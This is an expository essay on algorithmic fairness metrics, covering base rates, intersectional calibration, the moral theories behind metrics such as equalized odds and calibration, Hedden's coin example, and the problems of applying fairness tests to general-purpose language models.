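Much depends on base rates, so it matters how people measure them. COMPAS aims to predict new crimes, but the data record new arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates can exaggerate a real difference between groups or show one where none exists. A tool could then satisfy every metric when tested against recorded arrests but violate several if tested against actual crimes.

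Kusner and colleagues think the conflict comes from predicting the wrong thing. If belonging to the second group is what made people less likely to qualify, perhaps through worse schools, then in their view decisions shouldn't rest on recorded qualifications at all. They would have developers predict the part of the outcome that group membership didn't cause. That part is unrelated to group membership by construction, so the two groups have the same base rate and the conflict disappears. This works for someone who trusts the causal model, but it changes what is being predicted, and a hospital hiring surgeons still needs people who can operate now, whatever the reason others cannot.

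### Satisfying a metric for two groupings at once

The applicants also differ in other ways, such as sex. A model can satisfy a metric both for the two original groups and for women and men, yet still violate it for women in one of the groups. The following table shows an invented split by sex of the 75 qualified applicants in the example.

| Qualified applicants accepted | First group | Second group | Both groups |
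|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 23 of 25 (92%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Men | 17 of 25 (68%) | 15 of 15 (100%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| All | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 60 of 75 (80%) |

Equal opportunity holds between the groups and between the sexes, but a qualified woman from the second group has half the chance of a qualified man from that group.

Stewart (2022) proves in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* that the same thing can happen with calibration and equalized odds. In Stewart's example of seven people, six have a score of two thirds. Two thirds of those six have the trait, and so do two thirds of each group within the six (Black people, white people, women and men). But the score is too low for the one Black woman, who has the trait, and too high for the white women, only half of whom have it.

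A court faced the same problem in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over layoffs based on seniority. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a recession. The court allowed a claim about race or sex but not about the combination, and it noted that the company had hired women before 1964. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in an analysis that drew on this case.

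Checking the intersections first avoids the problem, since Stewart also proves that any metric that holds for every combination of race and sex holds for race and for sex separately. But the combinations soon contain few people. A model that accepts each qualified woman from the second group with a probability of 80% will accept five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time, so an auditor who checks dozens of such combinations should expect some false alarms.

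A developer also cannot ask for fairness to every possible group. Stewart shows that only a perfect tool is calibrated for every way of dividing a population. Any imperfect tool is miscalibrated for the group made up of exactly the people it misjudged.

Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed a compromise, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes. They choose a large but limited collection C of subgroups and require near-parity for all of them:

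max over c in C of |P(Ŷ = 1 | in c) − P(Ŷ = 1 | not in c)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference they allow. Training works as a game in which one program looks for the most accurate model and another looks for the subgroup with the worst violation, which the first must then correct. In their experiments, common methods for making models fair often satisfied a metric for each trait separately while substantially violating it for combinations of traits.

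### A weaker relative of calibration

Some researchers have tried to resolve the conflict between calibration and equalized odds by weakening one of them, but many attempts fail. One proposal, base rate tracking, requires only that the difference between a group's average score and its base rate be the same for every group. The scores of 80% and 20% in the applicant example fail this test, because the first group's average score is 50%, equal to its base rate, while the second group's is 41%, 16 points above its base rate. Other scores would not help, because base rate tracking is compatible with equalized odds only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal.

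Nielsen and Stewart propose a condition called Spanning, under which each group's base rate must lie somewhere between the lowest and the highest score in that group:

lowest score in the group ≤ p ≤ highest score in the group

Every calibrated tool satisfies Spanning, because calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, and an average can't lie outside the range of the scores. A tool violates Spanning if, for example, 25% of a group will reoffend but everyone in it has a score above 25%, which overstates the group's overall risk.

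Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalized odds when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. The applicant example shows this, since the base rates of 50% and 25% both lie between the scores of 20% and 80%. Researchers use "equalized odds" for at least three conditions, which compare average scores, error rates at a cutoff, or the whole distribution of scores. The example satisfies the last condition, which is the strictest, so the result doesn't depend on a lenient definition.

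An obvious objection is that Spanning is too easy to satisfy. A company could give one person in each group a score of 0% and another a score of 100%, and the group's base rate would always lie in between. Nielsen and Stewart reply that doing this could violate equalized odds, and that nobody can be sure of avoiding that without already knowing who has the trait. They propose Spanning as a necessary condition for fairness, to be combined with others.

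The reply deals with deliberate cheating, but Spanning lacks most of what makes calibration useful to the person reading the scores. In the applicant example, an employer can rely on a score of 80% for the first group, but only 57% of the people with that score in the second group are qualified. The employer couldn't tell this from knowing that the scores satisfy Spanning and equalized odds.

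## The moral theories behind each metric

A model that accepts 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 35 of 100 from another violates statistical parity. Whether this is unfair depends on what the employer owes the applicants. The model is unfair if every group has an equal claim to the jobs, but it may be fair if only qualified people have a claim, because in the example it accepts 80% of the qualified people in each group.

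Choosing which groups to compare also requires a moral premise. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, says that an employer who rejects left-handed people seems more irrational than unjust. The rejection would seem more unjust if handedness also affected who got schooling, credit and housing, as race and gender have. The chapter sets out six accounts of why discrimination is wrong, and they don't always agree. For example, the objection that discrimination demeans people covers religious discrimination, but the objection that nobody should suffer for a trait they can't control does not, because people can change their religion.

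### Formal equality of opportunity

Formal equality is the principle that group membership should make no difference to how people are treated. Under this principle, jobs should be open to anyone with the relevant qualifications, and it is wrong to judge people by a trait that has nothing to do with the work. The simplest way to apply this to a program is to delete race or gender from its data. Individual fairness, the rule of Dwork and colleagues that similar people should get similar treatment, is much the same idea when "similar" refers to current qualifications.

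Relying on this principle means assuming that the recorded qualifications measure what the job needs, and that nothing else in the data stands in for the deleted trait. Other details often do, as in Johnson's admissions example. Checking acceptance rates may not reveal the problem. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalize it on another so that the effects cancel out. Ferrara therefore trains a second program to guess people's group from how much each feature contributed to the decisions about them. If it guesses better than chance, the model is treating the groups differently.

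A deeper objection is that formal equality ignores how people came by their qualifications. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a society where prejudice keeps many women out of higher education. In that society, a hiring program that ignores gender and sets the same educational requirement for everyone satisfies formal equality, even though far fewer women than men can meet the requirement.

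### Separating merit from circumstance

Heidari and colleagues show which moral assumptions would turn several metrics into demands of fairness. They start from an economic model that divides the causes of a person's outcome into circumstance, c, and effort, e. Circumstance covers whatever people should not have to answer for, such as the family they grew up in. "Effort" is a misleading label, because it covers everything that can justify an inequality, and for some philosophers that includes talent. Opportunity is equal when

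F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e)

for every level of effort e and any two circumstances c and c′. F is the distribution of outcomes u, so people who are alike in effort must face the same prospects whatever their circumstances.

To apply this to a predictive model, they define a person's advantage as

u = a − d

where d is what the person should get on the basis of effort, and a is what the person actually gets. Suppose a qualified applicant merits acceptance (d = 1) and an unqualified one doesn't (d = 0). A qualified applicant whom the model rejects has an advantage of −1, and an unqualified applicant whom it accepts has an advantage of 1. A perfect model would give everyone 0. Real models make mistakes, and fairness requires that people with the same d have the same chance of gaining or losing from them, whatever their group.

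Different choices of a and d then produce different metrics:

| Metric | What a person merits (d) | What a person gets (a) | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The same for everyone | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | The true outcome | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | 1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise | Rawlsian |
| Predictive value parity | The prediction | The true outcome | Luck egalitarian |

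Predictive value parity is predictive parity plus the requirement that negative predictions be equally reliable across groups. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (Fish and Stark, 2022) summarizes the mapping with equalized odds as luck egalitarian and predictive value parity as Rawlsian, but the proofs support the version in the table.

Heidari and colleagues leave the question of which traits belong to circumstance to public deliberation. Their results therefore show which metric follows, given what a society decides people merit.

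### Rawlsian fair equality of opportunity

The political philosopher John Rawls argued that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their social background. On this view, an employer in a society that has kept women out of university takes part in an injustice even if it judges every application by the same rule.

Equalized odds follows if the true outcome reflects exactly what each person is accountable for. A qualified applicant's advantage is then 0 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so equal prospects for the qualified mean equal false negative rates across groups. An unqualified applicant's advantage is 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected, so equal prospects for the unqualified mean equal false positive rates across groups.

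The assumption about outcomes is hard to defend in the cases that worried Rawls. If the second group has half as many qualified applicants because its schools are worse, then being unqualified is partly due to circumstance. Heidari and colleagues warn that true labels at best record the current state of affairs, which past injustice may have shaped. Equalized odds can therefore be called Rawlsian and still allow differences in qualification that Rawls would condemn.

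Statistical parity avoids this problem by assuming that everyone merits the same. That is plausible for some goods, such as a vote or a place in a lottery, but it is a strong assumption for a job as a surgeon. Equal accuracy has a different weakness, because it measures advantage without distinguishing mistakes that help people from mistakes that hurt them. If a program sets salaries, this metric treats overpaying one employee the same as underpaying another by the same amount.

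Strict equality between groups is also open to the levelling-down objection, that a program can become more equal by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Rawls allowed inequalities that benefit the worst-off, and Heidari and colleagues propose something similar, maximizing the average benefit of the worst-off group. They compared this approach with an existing method on crime predictions for American neighbourhoods. The existing method nearly closed the gap in errors between majority-white and other neighbourhoods but left the worse-off group with much less benefit than the new approach did. However, they invented the formulas for benefit, and an approach that maximizes benefit should be expected to produce more of it. The experiment illustrates that a method can nearly equalize errors without producing good outcomes, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

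### Luck egalitarianism

Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust unless people are responsible for them. They go further than Rawls, because circumstances can also affect how much effort people make. The economist John Roemer proposed comparing each person's effort with that of others in the same circumstances.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. If education counts as effort and gender as circumstance, the Rawlsian rule gives Alice and Bob the same prospects. Roemer's rule gives Alice and Ben the same prospects, because Alice has the most education among the women and Ben has the most among the men. Alice may then get a better job than Bob, although they have the same education.

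Predictive value parity follows from this approach only if a person's predicted outcome reflects what they are accountable for, and the true outcome is what benefits or harms them. Heidari and colleagues describe an online course where both assumptions seem reasonable. Students who fail a difficult oral exam must wait a year to retake it, so a program predicts from their study habits whether they would pass. The prediction brings no benefit in itself, and students are largely responsible for how they have studied. Fairness then requires that students predicted to pass are equally likely to pass in every group.

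COMPAS, the court tool that ProPublica investigated, does not fit this pattern. A high-risk rating can lead to detention, so the benefit or harm comes from the decision as well as from what the defendant later does. Northpointe defended the tool by citing its predictive parity, but that defence would need a different moral argument.

The proof is also imprecise in treating acceptance and rejection as the only two ranks, because Roemer's ranks are percentiles. In the applicant example, the model accepts the top 50% of one group and the top 35% of the other. Someone who ranks above 60% of their own group is therefore accepted in the first group but rejected in the second, and predictive value parity does not prevent this. The connection to luck egalitarianism is strongest when the acceptance rates are equal.

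Heidari and colleagues trace the conflict between equalized odds and predictive value parity to two competing claims about what people are accountable for. They see no moral need to satisfy both metrics, because usually at most one of these claims is acceptable in a given context. This makes the impossibility results less troubling, but it doesn't settle disputes like the one over COMPAS, where people disagree about which claim is right.

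Merit may also be the wrong basis for a decision. In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) consider an employment agency with too few places on its support programmes. It could favour people who have contributed most to public welfare, choose everyone below a minimum standard of living, or give priority to those in the greatest hardship. They argue that metrics of equal opportunity suit only the first policy. An agency could replace merit with need and check that equally needy people have equal chances, but the metric would not determine how much more a very poor person's claim should count than a slightly poor person's.

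### Relational equality

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to treating equality as a matter of who gets what. She thinks egalitarians should try to end oppression and "create a community in which people stand in relations of equality to others". A caste system, for example, is wrong because some people have power over others and can look down on them, and distributing goods equally would not necessarily end that.

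Fish and Stark apply this idea to a simplified job market. A firm offers a worker low wages because it expects other firms to do the same. The worker has nowhere better to go and accepts, so the firm's expectation is never tested. The firm need not dislike the worker, and the worker may be just as skilled as people who earn more. Fish and Stark argue that enforcing statistical parity, equalized odds, individual fairness or counterfactual fairness would not prevent this, because comparing workers shows no difference if a firm treats them all equally badly.

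Relational equality doesn't support any of the usual metrics. Applying it requires knowing which groups already have lower standing and whether a decision lowers that standing further, and error rates don't show either. Fish and Stark define "blatant" relational unfairness for simple games in which every player knows the rules and payoffs, but they present this as a first step. The theory is therefore more useful to auditors for explaining what a good score can miss than for deciding what to calculate.

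### Accurate prediction as the whole of fairness

The opposite view is that a program treats people fairly if it predicts as accurately as the evidence allows. Libertarians use property rights to argue for a similar view. They hold that a company that obtained its data legitimately may use any program it likes, including one that uses race or gender to improve its predictions, but has no duty to make those predictions accurate.

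A stronger version makes accuracy a duty owed to the people the program scores. On this view, it is wrong to treat someone worse than the evidence about them warrants, and the natural metric is calibration with a single cutoff for everyone. Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, describe an argument of this kind about parole. If scores are calibrated and a board refuses parole to everyone above a certain risk, it applies the same standard of danger to every group. If it set a lower cutoff for one group, it would detain people who are less dangerous than others it releases.

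The argument assumes that releasing any future offender does the same harm, and that the records show who actually offends. Scores can also be calibrated without meeting the duty. A fire service that gave every woman the average score for women would be calibrated, but it would reject strong women whom a fitness test could have identified.

The most serious objection is that accuracy can compound an injustice. If discrimination has made members of one group less likely to repay a loan, an accurate program will refuse them more often because of what others did to them. Defenders of accuracy can reply that the remedy should come from elsewhere, perhaps from education or tax policy. That reply is stronger for a small lender than for a government, which is often responsible for those policies too.

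### What the data show about people

Part of the disagreement between these views is about facts. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) builds on a framework by the computer scientists Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, which distinguishes three spaces in any decision. The construct space holds what the employer wants to know, such as how well each applicant can sell. The observed space holds what the employer can see, such as CVs and interviews. The decision space holds the predictions.

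Friedler and colleagues then contrast two sets of assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", CVs reflect ability about equally well for every group, so differences between groups in the data are real differences in ability. Individual fairness then makes sense, while statistical parity would treat equally able people differently. Under "we're all equal", the groups have the same ability and any difference between their CVs comes from how employers measure ability, so statistical parity would correct the error.

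Hertweck and colleagues argue that "we're all equal" could mean either equal ability now or equal potential at birth. They call whatever happens between birth and now "life's bias". Suppose a bank's records show that women have repaid loans less often than men. Lenders may have given men more time to pay, which would make the records misleading. Or more women may be raising children alone, which makes repayment harder. The records would then be accurate but might reflect an unjust society. The bank can't tell from its data alone which explanation is right.

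This suggests using statistical parity if and only if groups have equal potential at birth and the difference in the data comes from biased measurement or injustice. Moral theories disagree about what counts as injustice. For example, parents in some cultures may be more likely to read to their children at bedtime. A luck egalitarian could object to the resulting advantage because no child chose it, while other philosophers see nothing unjust in it. They would disagree about whether to use statistical parity even if they agreed on every fact.

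### Two cases against a simple rule

Hertweck and colleagues then argue that the rule is wrong in both directions. In their first case, exposure to polluted air during pregnancy raises a child's risk of a severe disorder, which would otherwise be the same for every child. Discrimination has left one group poor and living near chemical factories, so more of its children have the disorder. A treatment during pregnancy cures the child but causes migraines about once a month for life, and a perfectly accurate test identifies who needs it.

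The difference between the groups is unjust, but statistical parity would be a mistake. To equalize treatment rates, doctors would have to leave a sick child untreated or give a healthy child a treatment that causes migraines. Nobody would have reason to prefer either to the accurate decision. The example is convincing largely because the test is perfect and the treatment harms people who don't need it. In hiring, by contrast, most applicants want the job whether or not they are qualified.

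In the second case, drones rescue people from a flood. One group mostly lives in a crowded city and another in thinly populated suburbs, because each mildly prefers neighbours from its own group. A drone saves more people in the city, so a program that maximizes rescues might make city residents ten times as likely to survive as suburban residents. No injustice produced this difference, but everyone has an equal claim to rescue, so Hertweck and colleagues think parity should carry some weight. In the terms of Heidari and colleagues, d is the same for everyone.

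The flood case is less decisive, because any move towards parity means more deaths, and Hertweck and colleagues accept a compromise between parity and saving lives. Together, the cases suggest that whether parity is right depends on what the decision does for each person as well as on what caused the difference.

### Hedden's coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden's claim that fairness requires at most calibration rests on an example. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, everyone in an invented population receives a coin at random. The coins are weighted, and each has its true chance of landing heads printed on it. Everyone then goes at random to room A or room B. A program reads each label, gives that number as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. The argument has three premises:

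1. If a perfectly fair program can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
2. The program that reads the coins is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.
3. That program can violate every criterion on Hedden's list of eleven except calibration within groups.

So fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration.

To establish the third premise, Hedden puts 20 people in each room. In Room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In Room B, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance of heads and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. If the tosses match these chances exactly, 10 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

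| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Ratio of the two error rates | 3 | 1 |
| Heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Tails predictions that are correct | 87.5% | 60% |
| Predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
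| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Heads predictions per actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Each row shows a violation of one criterion. The program makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50%, and no program could do better on average. The scores are still calibrated because each one is the coin's true chance. The usual impossibility results depend on unequal base rates, but here the program violates these criteria even though the base rates are equal.

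The first premise is hard to dispute and the third is arithmetic, so the argument depends on the second. Hedden supports it by pointing out that the program uses only the relevant fact about each person, and that the room does not affect that fact. He adds that the program would still be fair if people won or lost money according to its predictions.

Surviving one example does not prove that calibration is necessary. Hedden argues separately that without calibration, the same score would be different evidence about people from different groups. But calibration can conflict with formal equality. If the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that every coin in room A had a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance, a calibrated program would have to use the room, which Hedden would be inclined to allow.

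### Are people like coins?

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a reply to Hedden by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi. Tossing a coin a thousand times shows its chance of landing heads without information about any other coin, but a program that predicts whether someone will repay a loan relies on what other borrowers did. They argue that judging people by the behaviour of others is morally different, and might be fair only if it meets further conditions. They accept that Hedden has shown the metrics are not necessary for every possible program, but deny that this tells us much about machine learning.

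Hedden partly answers this with a second version of the example. A calibrated program predicts people's real behaviour from their real features, and the people are then assigned to two rooms at random. The error rates may again differ between the rooms, but it still seems wrong to say the program is unfair to anyone because of their room. This holds even if the program learned from other people's records.

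But both versions may seem fair because people were assigned to rooms at random. Everyone had the same chance of ending up in the room with more errors, and the rooms have no history of discrimination. Race, by contrast, affects where people live, how police treat them and what the records contain. Hedden accepts these differences but says that one fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't require it. That is logically correct, but it leaves open the narrower claim that fairness requires equal error rates between groups whose members have suffered from discrimination.

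### Predictions and decisions

Hedden's conclusion is about predictions. Hedden says that a decision based on them, such as a court's decision to detain everyone with a high score, may be unfair even if the scores are fair. Hedden suggests that the remedy may be to change how people act on the scores, for example by setting different cutoffs for different groups.

Kuppler and colleagues also want to separate prediction from decisions about allocating support. Prediction estimates a fact, such as who will still be unemployed in six months. A rule for allocating support needs a theory of justice, and an agency could apply several such rules to the same predictions. Separating the two tasks clears up some confusion, because people who argue about a metric are often disagreeing about what to do with a score.

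Because of this separation, Hedden's argument offers only limited reassurance. If a rating of "high risk" leads automatically to jail, some people who would not have reoffended are jailed, and they may have a complaint even if the underlying score is fair. Loi and Heitz argue that even miscalibrated scores are discriminatory only in some settings, depending on how the scores affect each group's interests.

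### What a score means for one person

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) argues against the usual reason for favouring calibration, that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whoever receives it. People belong to many groups at once, and the same score can correspond to a different outcome rate in each. In Hu's example, Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a risk score of 8 from a tool calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women.

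Calibration by race doesn't tell a judge which of these figures applies to Emily. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and haven't agreed on a solution. Adding more groups helps, but Hu points out that only a perfect tool is calibrated for every group. Hu also thinks a solution wouldn't rescue the argument, because anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's figure and wouldn't need the assurance that calibration is supposed to give.

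The example of rooms A and B doesn't reveal the problem because the people in it have no other traits. Hu's objection weakens the claim that calibration protects each individual, and therefore Hedden's reason for treating calibration differently from the other metrics. It is less damaging to a practical argument that Hu quotes from other researchers, who warn that scores miscalibrated by race give judges a reason to consider race. A court could want to remove that reason without believing that a score of 8 means the same for everybody. Hu allows that calibration might have some other justification.

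### Looking beyond comparisons between groups

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the whole debate is about the wrong question. Even if ProPublica had found identical error rates for Black and white defendants, it would still be controversial to jail people for crimes they haven't committed, based on a score they can hardly challenge. That objection applies to every defendant, so a comparison between groups can't capture it.

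Hiring tools are another example. Many vendors have their products audited for bias, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested one tool that rates applicants on video, adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video raised the score considerably. A tool that scores applicants on such irrelevant details could satisfy every group metric and still waste every applicant's time.

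Narayanan would study the whole system that makes the decision, including the organization around the program:

- **Validity.** Does the tool predict what its makers say it predicts?
- **Appeals.** Can people see why they lost and get a mistake corrected? In the Netherlands, false accusations of welfare fraud by an automated system led the government to resign.
- **Goals.** Who chose what the program should maximize, and did the public have a say? Programs that allocate organs for transplant have come to favour saving the most years of life over other values, with little debate.
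- **Thresholds.** How high must a risk be to justify the harm of acting on it? Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. They concluded that no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to detain.
- **Costs.** Would the money for a more accurate program do more good if it paid for help for more people?

These questions often matter more to the people involved than a difference of a few points in error rates. But comparing groups is still necessary. Narayanan himself complains that employers use automated interviews mostly for low-paid jobs, which compares groups across the labour market instead of within one program. He also credits campaigns about bias with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a program that rated women's CVs lower. He accepts that metrics can serve as warning signs but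 objects to treating them as targets.

Narayanan also doubts that scholars can settle how much inequality a company should correct. In 2016, white residents of American cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost. Philosophers can supply a principle to support almost any answer to how far Amazon should depart from that criterion, and Narayanan thinks the public has to choose through democratic politics. The table lists the premise that someone defending each metric would rely on in such a debate.

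| Metric | Moral premise | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring group membership | Irrelevant traits should not affect treatment | Other data can stand in for the trait, and qualifications can reflect earlier injustice |
| Individual fairness | People who are alike in relevant ways should get like treatment | People disagree about who is alike |
| Statistical parity | Everyone has an equal claim to the benefit | People may differ in need or qualification |
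| Equalized odds | People with the same true outcome merit the same chances | The recorded outcome may be the product of injustice |
| Equal accuracy | Mistakes should be equally common in every group | Some mistakes help people and others harm them |
| Predictive parity | People are accountable for their predicted outcome | The prediction relies on other people's behaviour and can itself cause harm |
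| Calibration within groups | A score should be equally good evidence about everyone | Each person belongs to many groups, and the score may be calibrated for only some of them |

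## Which metrics fit a general-purpose language model

To check a hiring model for equalized odds, an auditor needs a defined population of applicants, a decision about each of them, and the truth about who was qualified. Checking for statistical parity requires only the first two. When a language model replies to a question about student debt, there are no applicants, the reply doesn't accept or reject anyone, and no later event will show whether it was correct.

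Chu, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Fairness in Large Language Models*, make a similar point about group metrics, which require counting how many members of each group receive each label. They suggest looking instead at how a model represents words, for example whether "doctor" is closer to words for men than to words for women. Auditors can measure these associations, but the experiment with Chilean surnames found no clear link between them and decisions.

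Whether a fairness metric applies depends on how the model is used as much as on the model itself. A narrower task can supply the population, decisions and outcomes that general-purpose use lacks. If a recruiter asks the model for a yes or no on each of 200 résumés, the applicants are the population, the answers are the decisions, and the job performance of the people hired eventually provides outcomes.

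### The argument that no language model can be fair

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a general-purpose model cannot satisfy even one demanding metric across all its uses. Their claim goes further than the theorems of Chouldechova and Kleinberg, which concern combinations of metrics, but it is less rigorous because they offer no mathematical proof.

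One approach to fairness is to ignore group membership. A bank can do this by deleting the gender column from its loan records, but it is harder with text because details about a person's background can be part of the meaning. Suppose a story explains that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting the mention of Portugal would remove the hint that she went to Brazil and spoke the language. Models can also guess an author's age, location and gender from ordinary Reddit posts.

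This is convincing about training data, but it matters less for a particular use, because an employer can remove names and pronouns from résumés before the model reads them, then check whether its decisions still differ between groups. Ignoring group membership is also a doubtful goal, as the example of the insurer who overcharged drivers of red cars shows.

Anthis and colleagues next argue that one model serves too many populations and purposes, citing a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no useful model can be fair for every mix of people it might be used on. The hiring model that accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones is an example. In a town where half of each group is qualified, it accepts 50% of both groups and satisfies statistical parity. In a town where half of one group and a quarter of the other are qualified, it accepts 50% and 35%, which violates statistical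 parity. Equalized odds would still hold in the second town, but only if the model's error rates stayed the same there.

The purposes a model serves can also conflict. A lender may want a model that ignores gender, but removing gender would make the model worse for a doctor who needs it to consider pregnancy. Anthis and colleagues add that early attempts to remove gender from word embeddings mostly hid it.

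The argument rules out certifying a model as fair across all uses, but it doesn't show that the model must be unfair in any particular use. The prompt usually reveals the task, so a model could use gender for a medical question and disregard it for a loan. Anthis and colleagues think current training methods are too crude to achieve this. They leave open how closely a model could satisfy a metric in practice, which only experiments can settle.

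Their claim that a system made of fair components can still be unfair is the hardest to dispute. Suppose two models each accept half of the men and half of the women who apply, and a company interviews only people whom both models accept. If the models always agree about men but their judgements of women are unrelated, half of the men get an interview and only a quarter of the women do. The company's process then violates statistical parity even though each model satisfies it.

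*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied a process of this kind, in which one model summarizes résumés and another assesses the candidates. Across nearly a million summaries, the facts stayed largely the same when the candidate's name changed, but the evaluative wording varied, mostly in extreme cases. In simulated hiring, this made decisions less stable in both directions instead of consistently harming one group. An audit that compares only average results could miss that instability, but an auditor can still run a different test on the whole process.

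Anthis and colleagues also consider fairness to the people who write the text. A search engine can share visitors fairly among websites, but a chatbot that explains how to roast coffee beans may send no visitors to any of them. In that case, the usual fairness metrics for search engines can't be applied because there is no traffic to compare.

They think much can be done, despite the title of their paper. They want developers to tell outside researchers how people use the models, and they favour designing tests for a specific use together with the people it affects. They also suggest using AI to run such tests at scale, and hope models will eventually follow a general instruction to be fair in any context. However, they warn that a model enforcing fairness could repeat its own blind spots.

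### When groups should get different answers

A synagogue is hiring an executive director. May it consider only Reform Jews, only Presbyterians, or must it disregard religion? Under American law it may restrict the job to Reform Jews, so a model that always ignores religion gets the question wrong. It comes from Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, who use "difference awareness" for the ability to treat groups differently where facts or stated values call for it. They sort tests of bias by what they ask:

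- **Descriptive tests** ask about the world as it is. The synagogue question is one, because the law settles the answer.
- **Normative tests** ask what ought to happen, so their makers have to state a value. One question asks whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet in a costume contest with a cash prize.
- **Correlation tests** record what a model links together without saying whether it should match the world or an ideal. A typical one compares how a model continues "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as".

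Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and report that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. The 32 are really 30 separate benchmarks, because two have two parts and were counted twice. Only three had a clearly specified question whose right answer required treating groups differently. More than half of the tests were correlation tests, and it is hard to say what a good score on those means.

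Their own benchmarks consist of eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set the groups should get different answers, and in the other half they should get the same answer. Here is an invented result for one set:

| | First group | Second group | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups differ (first group is correct) | A = 600 | B = 100 | C = 300 |
| Groups don't differ | D = 120 | E = 80 | F = 800 |

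Wang and colleagues define two metrics:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C) = 600 / 1,000 = 0.60

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E) = 600 / 800 = 0.75

DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model gets right. CtxtAware (contextual awareness) falls when the model also reports differences where there are none. Random answers would score one third on both. A model that always answers "no difference" gets 0 for DiffAware, although it would do very well on most of the older tests. A model that always picks a group, and picks the correct one whenever the groups differ, gets 1 for DiffAware but 0.5 for CtxtAware.

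The tests covered ten models from 2024, two each from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families. GPT-4o and the smaller Gemma model were the fairest on two popular older benchmarks, with scores of at least 0.95, but on the new metrics they rarely scored above 0.75. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but were no better on DiffAware.

When Wang and colleagues tried four instructions to be unbiased on three of the larger models, DiffAware scores fell in nearly every case. For example, models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation could switch to saying that neither sex was. Instructions to pay attention to group differences raised DiffAware scores on the normative questions but generally lowered CtxtAware scores. This is evidence against the idea that a general instruction could make a model fair in every context, at least for models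 of that generation.

The normative scores are harder to interpret than the descriptive ones. A wrong answer to a descriptive question, such as one about employment law, is an error. But one normative set assumes that employers should make extra effort to recruit underrepresented groups into well-paid jobs, so a model that consistently applied formal equality would fail it. Wang and colleagues accept that people will disagree with some of their values, and they advise users to pick the sets that suit their purpose and not to average the eight scores.

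### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini varied the race and gender of the people in its pictures even when the prompt described a historical setting where nearly everyone was a white man. Google apologized for the pictures, the best known of which showed racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

These pictures would have scored well on a metric that counts how often each group appears. Such a metric might be reasonable for a prompt like "a doctor", although Anthis and colleagues note that it is an open question whether pictures of a CEO should show equal numbers of women and men or match the proportions among CEOs where the user lives. For German soldiers in 1943, the right mix depends on the historical record, so no single target mix can suit both prompts.

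A better test would borrow the structure of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks. Half the prompts would be ones where the facts determine who should appear, and they would be scored on accuracy. The other half would be ones where the facts leave that open, and they would be scored on how closely the outputs match a mix of people that someone has chosen and defended. Sorting the prompts would be the difficult part, since even historians might disagree about who would have been in a crowd in a Roman port.

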